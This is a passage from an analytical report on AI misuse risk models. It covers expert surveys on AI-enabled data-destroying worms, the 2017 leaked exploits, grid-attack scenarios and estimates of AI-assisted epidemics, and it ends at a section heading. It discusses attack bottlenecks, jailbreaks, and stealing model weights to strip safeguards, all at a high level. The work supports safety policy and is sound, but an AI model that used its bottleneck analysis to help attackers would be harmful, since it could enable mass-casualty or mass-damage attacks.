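A related objection is that the four factors may not vary independently, as the simulated range of $90 million to $1.44 billion assumed. If they all rise and fall together, the range widens to the one rejected earlier, $22.5 million to $5.76 billion, and the average rises from about $510 million to $1.5 billion, even though the best guess and range for each factor stay the same. The average would fall if high values of some factors went with low values of others, for example because heavy losses led to better defences.

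SaferAI's models already capture some of these links. All the factors depend on how capable the AI system is, and each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, so an expert who is generally pessimistic is pessimistic across all the factors in that run. The models leave out links among the remaining uncertainties. SaferAI could add them with copulas, formulas that tie several distributions together, but doubts that this would help if experts estimated the links poorly. An easier precaution would be to run the simulation twice, once with independent factors and once with strongly linked ones, and to distrust any ranking that changes.

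The most important factor missing from the models for choosing mitigations is attackers' access to the AI system. The models assume that attackers can use all of the system's capabilities, because determined users can still get round the safeguards of leading systems. SaferAI proposes adding the probability that an attacker gains such access. Refusals, identity checks and restricted release all work by lowering that probability, so the models can't be used to compare them without it. If identity checks kept 40% of the gangs in the invented example from using the AI system, and those gangs carried on as they would have without it, the checks would avert 40% of the $240 million marginal risk, or $96 million a year. SaferAI's published models complete the first three steps from scenario to ranking, but not this step of estimating how much harm a mitigation averts.

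## Cyber misuse: a survey on AI-enabled computer worms

In July 2026 Halstead and Righetti published a risk model for computer worms that destroy data. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the model's factors, the total risk and the effect of two mitigations. SaferAI's cyber models don't include direct estimates of total risk or mitigations.

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, so its author does not have to break into each one separately. The study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, and counts economic losses to victims and their suppliers and customers. It leaves out worms that spy, damage machinery or change their own code after release. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) describes an adaptive worm from the University of Toronto that exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate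 network in a week, so part of the excluded risk may already be growing.

### The leak of 2017

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea had used them in a worm called WannaCry and Russia in another called NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever.

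The stolen tools included what the study calls elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one infects a computer without its user doing anything, gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and works on more than ten million machines. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Two major worms appeared soon after such exploits became free, which suggests that obtaining them had been the main obstacle to making such worms.

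Willing attackers are easier to find. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were less well protected, individual hackers regularly released worms that spread around the world.

However, the leak also suggests that building the rest of a worm takes skill, even when the exploits are available. Thousands of individual hackers could download the same tools, but none of them released a comparable worm before most users had installed the patches. Even the North Korean version contained serious errors. The need for this skill has a large effect on the estimates.

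### A hypothetical test result

Respondents estimated the risk twice, first assuming no further improvement in AI and then assuming a hypothetical result called Elite Exploit Uplift. In this result, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the leading AI models lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, find flaws and write elite exploits after three months of full-time effort. Unless told otherwise, respondents assumed that the models had no safeguards and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

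This condition is closer to real attacks than the benchmark scores in SaferAI's models, because respondents do not have to guess how performance on hacking exercises carries over to practice. But it is much harder to test than a benchmark, which a developer can run in an afternoon, because the study would need dozens of hackers for three months and might produce dangerous exploits.

Respondents typically expected the result around 2030. Their answers predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that wrote working exploits far more often than its predecessor. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that an unrestricted, open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition.

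The study sorts attackers into five classes by the largest operation they can carry out. The numbers of attackers are rough estimates from the survey.

| Class | Examples | Budget for one operation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Amateur hackers | Up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Professionals | Skilled hackers working alone | Up to $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Organised groups | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists | Up to $1 million | 100–1,000 |
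| Capable states | North Korea, Iran | Up to $10 million | 10–50 |
| Leading states | United States, China, Russia | Up to $1 billion | About 5 |

Elite Exploit Uplift describes the professionals, who are numerous and mostly can't write such exploits today.

### From five classes to one figure

The model needs two probabilities for each class *i*. Capability is the chance that an actor in the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it wanted to. Willingness is the chance that at least one actor in the class would launch one if it could. The calculation has three parts:

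- *pᵢ* = capability*ᵢ* × willingness*ᵢ*
- chance of at least one attack = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)
- expected damage from the first attack = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack

The symbol ∏ means the product of every class's chance of not attacking. Adding the five values of *p* would count a year with two attackers twice. The model stops at the first attack because that attack could lead to better defences or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not think they could model either effect well.

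Capability consists of writing the elite exploit and building the rest of the worm. The researchers' own central estimates, assuming no further AI progress, are as follows, and *p* is calculated from them.

| Class | Can write elite exploits | Can build the rest | Willing | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Organised groups | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
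| Capable states | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The chance that at least one class of actor attacks in a given year is about 4.2%. States account for almost all of this risk, because the hackers who are willing to release a worm can't make one.

Halstead and Righetti set the damage per attack at $1 billion to $150 billion. If those figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the average attack causes about $39 billion in damage, and the expected damage is about $1.6 billion a year.

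If AI raised the professionals' chance of writing elite exploits from 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, their *p* would become 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%. The overall chance of an attack would rise to 5.8%, adding about $0.6 billion a year. If the same AI system also raised their chance of building the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the overall chance would be 14.4% and the addition about $4 billion. In this model, removing the main obstacle therefore has fairly little effect while the second one remains. Halstead and Righetti expect a model that writes excellent exploits to be good at the other programming tasks as well. That seems likely, but a test of exploit writing alone would not show it.

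The study's full simulation, which uses ranges for the probabilities and the damage, gives a marginal risk of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimates are very uncertain. For the researchers, the experts and the superforecasters, the top of the 90% interval for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

### Ten thousand hackers with one ability

For simplicity, the model assumes that all actors in a class are equally capable. A 25% capability for professionals therefore means a 25% chance that all of them can write elite exploits and a 75% chance that none can. Elite Exploit Uplift instead describes a world in which a quarter of professionals definitely can.

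Suppose 50 professionals would release a worm if they could, 25% of professionals can write the exploit, and 8% can build the rest of the worm. If the two skills are independent, 2% of professionals have both. The chance that at least one of the 50 willing professionals has both is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The model's formula instead gives 0.25 × 0.08 × 1, or 2%, where the 1 is the probability that at least one professional is willing.

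The true figure is probably in between. If the rest of the worm is hard for one professional, it is probably hard for most of them, so their chances of success are linked. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better because willingness depends on the size of the class. This change would also allow ability to vary within the class.

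The formula also treats the classes as independent, but the 2017 attacks were not, because both attackers used tools from the same leak. The shared leak also weakens the historical baseline. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms with losses of at least $1 billion since 2009, which implies a chance of around 13% a year and average damage on the order of $1 billion a year. If both attacks needed the same leak, however, the two worms count as only one independent event.

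### The cost of an attack

Halstead and Righetti considered the cost of an attack a question of economics rather than cybersecurity, so they did not ask respondents about it. They supplied the model's low and high damage figures themselves and took the probabilities from respondents.

Even the cost of past worms is uncertain. The best study of NotPetya that the researchers found counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. It left out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. It also left out rivals' gains, so its estimate could be too low or too high. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about his country's losses, gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion.

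A future worm could be worse, since both attacks did less damage than they might have. A security researcher found a kill switch in WannaCry's code that largely stopped it after about seven hours. By then it had infected some 230,000 computers, and infections were doubling every 1.2 hours. If they had continued at that rate, and damage had grown in proportion, the cost would have reached $6 billion after two more hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen.

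Halstead and Righetti reject the higher figures because defenders would disconnect their machines, and because a company that has already stopped work with a tenth of its computers infected loses much less when the rest are infected. The insurer Lloyd's estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion across three scenarios for a severe worm. Its estimates put the cost per infected computer at under $3,000, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. Computers are also better protected than in 2017, so the researchers take about $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

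The lower limit varies within the study. It is $10 billion in the discussion of damage and $1 billion in the risk model. When the researchers convert respondents' direct answers into dollars, they use a third range, $10 billion to $100 billion. On lognormal curves, the choice has these effects:

| Range for one attack | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $150 billion | $12 billion | $39 billion |
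| $10 billion to $150 billion | $39 billion | $54 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $32 billion | $40 billion |

Raising the lower limit to $10 billion would therefore triple the typical damage in the risk model, before any respondent had changed an answer.

### Who answered

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part (two of the experts completed a shorter version). In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, all 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered again. Participants received about $700 on average.

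Before answering, the respondents read a 16-page version of the study that left out the researchers' own estimates, which might have anchored their answers. They did not discuss the questions with each other or get a chance to revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. The survey therefore lacked the steps that distinguish Delphi and IDEA from an ordinary questionnaire. Some of the disagreement may come from misunderstandings that a short conversation would have cleared up.

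The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. With four experts, the median is the midpoint between the two middle answers. If the answers were 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median would be 40%. Replacing the expert who answered 60% with one who answered 5% would lower it to 12.5%.

Halstead and Righetti report that they, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agree on the size of the risk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey where evidence on an actor's abilities was thin. They did this for the ability of organised groups and capable states to write elite exploits, and for the ability of the three weaker classes to build the rest of a worm.

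### Where respondents disagreed

The second wave produced these medians for a world without further AI progress.

| Class | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters | Can write elite exploits: experts | Can write elite exploits: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Professionals | 85% | 99% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Organised groups | 60% | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| Capable states | 57% | 18% | 27% | 70% |
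| Leading states | 35% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

Both groups' median estimates imply that some hobbyist would very likely release a worm if able to, and that the leading states can very likely write the exploits. The groups' medians differ more on the classes in between and on whether states would want to release a worm. Individual estimates varied widely, with those for willingness ranging from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class, including hobbyists. Some experts gave capable states a 1–5% chance of being able to write elite exploits, while several others put it above 50%.

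The gap is largest for organised groups, which the researchers think are only 4% likely to include a willing attacker. They argue that criminals want to make money without attracting too much attention. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had become too notorious. The argument is good for criminal gangs but weaker for terrorists, whom the study puts in the same class. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm, but it is unclear whether any has had the ability.

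The question about states concerns their intentions, so more technical expertise may not help much in answering it. Russia suffered from NotPetya itself and has not released a similar worm since, which supports the lower estimates. But the experts may have given more weight to the fact that two states released worms as soon as they had the means.

These disputes change which mitigation looks best. When the formula combines these medians with those for building the rest of the worm, leading states account for about four-fifths of the experts' baseline risk. For the superforecasters, organised groups and capable states account for about two-fifths each. A safeguard that stops criminals from using an AI model would do little to reduce the risk the experts estimate, since leading states can already write the exploits without AI.

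### Direct estimates of the same risk

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the chance that at least one data-damaging worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the total damage from all such worms that year. The table gives the medians. The baseline chances are derived from the reported increases of 3.5 times for experts and three times for superforecasters.

| Direct estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | Elite Exploit Uplift |
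|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a $10 billion attack: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Total damage: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Total damage: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline chances into expected damage from the first attack, using their damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion. The result is $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). The intervals describe uncertainty about the long-run average, not the range of losses in a single year. Most years would have no such attack, and in a year with one the loss would be at least $10 billion.

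The direct estimates of total damage imply a marginal risk of $52 billion for experts and $23 billion for superforecasters, whereas the model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The model covers only the first attack, while the direct question covers every attack in the year. A large gap between direct and calculated estimates can indicate that respondents distrust the model, but the difference in scope could also explain this one.

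The question about the chance of a single $10 billion attack allows a fairer comparison. The middle row below is the increase in that chance multiplied by an average damage of $40 billion.

| Estimate of marginal risk per year | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, asked directly | $52 billion | $23 billion |
| First attack of at least $10 billion, from the chance stated directly | About $12 billion | About $4 billion |
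| First attack, from the risk model | Roughly $1–10 billion | Roughly $1–10 billion |

Most of the gap is between the first two rows, which both come from direct answers in the same survey wave. Doubt about the risk model can't explain this difference, because neither row uses the model.

Very large losses probably explain some of it. Respondents spread their probabilities over ranges of total damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% baseline chance to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That 0.1% chance adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to an expected total of about $10 billion. The 35% chance of losses between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $350 million. The researchers' range for a single attack excludes trillion-dollar losses. They find the baseline totals implausible because these are about ten times the historical average, and they give them less weight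 than the other estimates.

The last two rows are much closer, partly because both use the researchers' damage figures. Comparing them therefore tests only the probabilities.

The probabilities agree less well. Applying the model's formula to the second-wave medians gives a baseline chance of an attack of about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. If damages follow a lognormal curve from $1 billion to $150 billion, about 55% of attacks would cost at least $10 billion, so the chance of an attack that costly is about 21% for the experts and 14% for the superforecasters. Their direct answers were about 12% and 5%. These calculations are rough, because medians for different factors may come from different people. Still, the model's estimate looks too high here, whereas it looked too low in the comparison of total damage.

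The direct estimates of AI's effect are also inconsistent with the formula. The median expert gave professional hackers a 0% chance of building the rest of a worm without AI, so in the formula, teaching those hackers to write elite exploits would add nothing to the risk. Yet the experts' direct estimate of the risk more than tripled. They may expect AI to help with the other tasks too, or take the test result as a sign that stronger attackers have also improved, as several respondents suggested.

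Some of the difference could also come from when the questions were asked and who answered them. The direct answers date from the summer of 2025, and the capability and willingness figures from the following winter. By then, half the experts had dropped out and Anthropic had reported on hackers' misuse of its models. A cleaner test would ask the same people, in one sitting, for the chance of an attack costing at least $1 billion, and then show each person the chance implied by their own answers about the five classes.

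### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

First-wave respondents also compared the unrestricted open-weight release with two other policies, assuming that AI had reached Elite Exploit Uplift.

Under the first policy, developers keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and protect it against jailbreaks (tricks that bypass refusals). Under the second, the public at first gets only this protected version, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted one. After four months, anyone can download the unrestricted model.

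The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected a $10 billion attack to be less likely under each policy than under unrestricted release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small. The study did not find a consensus on which policy is best.

Respondents expected deployment safeguards to work mainly against hobbyists and professionals. More sophisticated attackers could get around a model's refusals, or steal the model, remove its protections and sell exploits to others. Developers can look for suspicious patterns among their users, but a security researcher testing software for flaws may look much like a criminal. Refusals also hinder defenders who want to find and fix the same flaws.

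How much this matters depends on which attackers cause the added risk. In the earlier illustration, AI raised the chance of an attack from 4.2% to 14.4% entirely through professional hackers. Safeguards that halved the professionals' contribution would reduce the chance of an attack to about 9.3% and avert roughly $2 billion a year. If states caused the added risk instead, the same safeguards might avert almost nothing.

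Many respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to check and may find more flaws than they can patch. Some also thought that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of popular software plausibly install a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. That would leave defenders one to three and a half of the four months to find the flaws and write the patches.

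Part of any estimated benefit may also come from delay itself. If respondents judged the policy over one calendar year and the open release came at the end of April, attackers would have the model for only eight months. If the monthly risk were constant, the delay would cut that year's added risk by about a third even if defenders did nothing with the extra time, but it would not lower the next year's risk. Asking about a period of two or three years would separate the benefit of repairs from the benefit of waiting.

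The survey covers the steps from scenario to ranking up to the effects of individual mitigations, but it does not weigh those effects against costs. It also measures them against unrestricted open release, which is a problem for developers who already restrict their models. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, so it needs to know what a further restriction or a wider release would change.

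### Working back from $100 billion

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, also from July 2026, sets the damage at $100 billion and works out what an attacker would have to do to cause it, whereas the worm study starts with an AI capability and estimates the damage.

The study describes a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. It considers two ways to cause this: physically damaging critical equipment, or setting off a spreading blackout and keeping it going. The main difficulty with both is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, and neither has a single technical obstacle comparable to the need for elite exploits.

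This makes it hard to choose a test that should trigger safeguards against a grid attack. A developer worried about worms can check whether its model helps people write elite exploits, but no single test result would show that an attack on the grid had come within reach. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly mitigations aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let less skilled attackers black out much of the country would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and fear of retaliation appears to hold them back, so it is unclear how giving them better tools would change the risk.

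Working backwards avoids some of the worm study's problems, because experts don't have to guess how many hackers are willing to attack or what the average attack would cost. But it gives no probability and therefore no expected harm, so it can't show whether protecting the grid would avert more damage per dollar than protecting against worms.

GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier and may be a more useful threshold. If damage is proportional to the number of people affected and the length of the blackout, $10 billion corresponds to about ten million people without power for a week. That would still be around 1,000 times the disruption of the worst recorded attack on a power grid.

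## Biological misuse: estimates of AI-enabled epidemics

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so experts on biological misuse have to judge a chain of events that nobody has completed, whereas estimates of cybercrime losses can start from thousands of real attacks. Two studies from 2025 estimate the risk with and without AI, and one also estimates the effect of mitigations.

### Why biology is harder to estimate than cyber

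*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm from both cyber and biological misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Incident reports and simulated networks provide some data on each term for cyber, but in biology there is almost nothing to observe for any of them, so later evidence can't correct a bad estimate. The paper calculates an illustrative annual loss for cyber and proposes a test result that should trigger safeguards. For biology, it leaves the number of attempts and the harm per success blank and concludes that the evidence does not yet support a threshold.

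The possible harm also varies widely. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, while COVID-19 killed about 20 million people worldwide in three years. Estimates therefore depend heavily on the minimum death toll a study counts. California's law on advanced AI counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, while the two 2025 studies start at 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

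Tests of AI systems cover only part of what an attacker would need to do. Scale Labs reports that novices with AI help outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biology tests, but a trial in a real laboratory found no statistically significant benefit from the AI systems of mid-2025. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and find that most tests measure the early ones, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. The later stages depend more on materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work.

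Suppose an attack has one planning stage with a 50% chance of success and two practical stages with a 5% chance each. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.125%. An AI system that makes planning certain to succeed raises this to 0.25%, so help with planning can at most double the overall chance. If AI instead doubles the chance at each practical stage, the overall chance quadruples.

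Anterola and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may turn practical obstacles into informational ones. Some stages can also be completed by any of several routes, and a model that includes only one will underestimate the risk.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, concluded that the scientific evidence available at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so its assessment of their abilities is out of date. But its criticism that the theory connecting those abilities to actual harm is uncertain still applies to both 2025 studies.

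### A survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute published the larger of the two studies in July 2025. It recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Among the specialists, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some came from leading molecular biology laboratories, but others from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose participants may worry about the subject more than biologists in general do.

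The question was direct. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, without breaking the risk into factors. They then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what AI systems could do, and under further assumptions about mitigations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist's answers included these:

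| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both mitigations in place | 0.4% |

Several other capabilities also raised the median to around 1.5%. The superforecasters' results were similar, unlike in the 2022 tournament, where the two groups' medians for extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100. The event in the 2025 survey was far milder and only three years away, which may be why the groups disagreed less.

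The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI will have the capability by then and is not strictly a baseline for the risk without it. If a specialist gave that a 10% chance, the risk without the capability, *x*, would satisfy 0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × *x*, so *x* would be about 0.17%. The marginal risk would then be 1.33 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.2 from subtracting 0.3% from 1.5%. Most participants expected the capabilities to arrive only after 2030, so the correction is probably small.

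### How far the answers spread

The institute's chart shows 95% confidence intervals around the specialists' medians. These intervals indicate how much the median might change with a different sample of specialists, and they are usually much narrower than the spread of individual opinions.

A later survey from the same institute gives a better idea of that spread. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a similar event was in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

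Because the answers are so far apart, the method used to pool them matters more than usual. The quartiles alone imply only that the average is at least 0.33%. If the quarter of the panel with the highest estimates averaged 5%, the whole panel's average would be at least 1.3%, more than four times its median.

The later survey supports one of the first survey's conditional estimates. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to assume that half of novices could complete three basic laboratory tasks, and the median risk was 1.3%. The first survey's estimate was 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza. The tasks differ, but the two panels apparently held similar views on how much laboratory skill matters.

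The second survey casts doubt on reading the 1.5% as a forecast for any world in which AI matches the team of virologists on the test. An AI system had already done so by April 2025, months before that survey, but the second panel's median was still 0.3%, not close to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and some of the second may not have known about the test result. The first panel may also have treated an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every respect. In any case, the 1.5% is an answer to a hypothetical question that specialists considered before the event, and quoting it as their estimate of the current risk is a mistake.

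Both surveys also cover more than misuse by individuals. Neither survey excludes attacks by states, and the second counts laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases as "human-caused".

### Two mitigations and one combined result

The first survey covered two broad mitigation policies. One required developers to keep the strongest models' weights private and protect them against jailbreaks. The other required companies in major economies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, the policies lowered the median specialist's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing nearly nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3%.

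That is a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. Since the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the two policies would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, they would prevent about 21,000.

The combined result is not enough to work out how much each policy reduces the risk. If their effects were independent and each policy removed the same proportion of the added risk, either one alone would remove about 68% of it, lowering the risk from 1.25% to about 0.6%. Whichever policy a government introduced first would cut the risk by 0.64 percentage points, and the second would cut it by only a further 0.21. But one policy could instead account for almost all of the combined reduction, so ranking them requires a separate estimate for each policy alone.

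A developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule to keep weights private protects only against future models. If an openly available model had already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, most of the protection would have to come from screening.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

The second study, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), goes through the factors of a risk model. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose them partly because they are among the least capable attackers today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. The study defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

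He multiplies six factors: the number of people with the necessary means, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how often such people try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

In the main AI scenario, AI systems pass two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, they enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. In the second, they help graduates produce attack plans that a panel of national security specialists rates as satisfactory. The model assumes no mitigations. The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row is calculated from the others.

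| Factor | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

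In his tables, Righetti describes the 67% and 26% as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his totals fit only if they are the share who succeed. The row stays the same in the AI scenario because he assumes better planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the additional people who reach this stage.

The last row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year without the AI system and 0.057 with it. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulation, which uses ranges rather than single values, gives 0.15% without the system (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). At 12.75%, lone attackers would cause an epidemic about once every eight years.

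GovAI's web page for the study gives a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Those figures match the median estimates of the study's outside reviewers, and it is unclear from either version which is newer. The full report's 0.15% and 1.05% are better to use for Righetti's own view because readers can follow the calculation behind them.

AI also changes the source of the risk. PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of expected attacks without AI, but graduates account for about 60% with it, because there are more than a hundred times as many graduates as PhD biologists. A mitigation aimed at professional laboratories would therefore address most of the risk without AI, but about a fifth of it with AI.

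### Where the numbers come from

The evidence is much better for some factors than for others. The number of graduates comes from education statistics, which are good for the United States and rougher for the rest of the world. The share of graduates who could make a virus comes from interviews, published disagreements among specialists and answers from the institute's survey.

To judge laboratory success, Righetti also had to estimate how long people would keep trying. He used records of terrorist plots and forecasters' answers, and compared them with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of people give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who would work for a month would continue for a year. An AI system that helps only the most patient attackers would add little to the total, because most novices would already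 have given up.

The rate of attempts is the weakest input to these estimates. Public records leave out many abandoned and foiled plots. For the poison ricin, they imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of attempts was above ten a year. He gives a range of 0.03 to 3 attempts per million PhD biologists per year, a factor of 100.

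The estimated 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rests partly on a 40% chance that any currently known pathogen design could cause one. Survey estimates of that second probability clustered at two extremes, so few respondents held a view near the middle value. The uncertainty is also common to all attackers. If no known design can cause an epidemic, every attempt to cause one with a known design will fail, but if some can, the risk per attempt is much higher than 20%. The experiments that would settle the question could be dangerous, so the usual advice to collect more data is poorly suited to it.

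Righetti based his estimate of deaths on natural epidemics, which are well documented but an imperfect substitute. Most of the historical curves he compared imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the range fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He settled on 2.5 million, with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

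### From a probability to deaths and dollars

Multiplying an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the annual risk by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500 additional expected deaths a year. US government agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, and Righetti uses the Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of about $8.75 million per death avoided, which gives a total of roughly $197 billion a year.

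Righetti's headline figures are lower. He reports that deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000, or about $105 billion. The difference arises because his 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated totals, while the 2.5 million is close to the average of a curve with a long upper tail and a median of only about 1 million.

The medians are too low to use as estimates of expected harm, which is an average. His 90% intervals are 146 to 35,000 deaths without the AI system and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If both estimates are lognormal with the published medians, the average is about 8,000 deaths without the system and 58,000 with it.

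| Method | Additional deaths per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the published medians | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Central probabilities times the average death toll | 22,500 | $197 billion |
| Averages of lognormal curves fitted to the intervals | About 50,000 | About $440 billion |

All three rows come from the same expert judgements. The last row is closest to the definition of expected harm, but it depends on the assumed curve. Comparing Righetti's $105 billion with an average from a cyber model would underrate the biological scenario, perhaps by a factor of four.

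Willingness and the death toll affect the total most because the range for each spans a factor of about 100. The estimated number of PhD biologists spans a factor of ten, and the chance of an epidemic spans a factor of four. With the probabilities at their central values, a death toll of 100,000 gives 900 additional deaths a year, and a toll of 10 million gives 90,000.

Righetti also assumes that once people know AI can help them, twice as many graduates and other non-specialists will try. Without that assumption, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase depends on it. No test of an AI system can measure this effect. In his sensitivity analysis, the annual total stays under 10,000 deaths if graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and under 33,000 if their willingness to try rises to one per million, but it exceeds 100,000 if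 both rise.

In a more severe scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but Righetti's central death toll quadruples to 10 million and his upper figure reaches 100 million. The median annual total is 52,000 deaths, with a 90% interval of about 4,000 to 985,000. Most of the added harm comes from worse epidemics, so it would not show up in a study that reported only the probability of an epidemic.

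The choice of unit also affects comparisons with cyber harm. The value of $8.75 million per death is an American figure, though the deaths could occur anywhere, and it leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic disruption. GovAI's page equates about 10,000 deaths with $120 billion, or $12 million each. Anterola and colleagues prefer to count casualties directly, which avoids a debatable conversion. They point out that anyone comparing biological and cyber harm can still use a value per death to convert casualties into dollars.

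### Eleven reviewers

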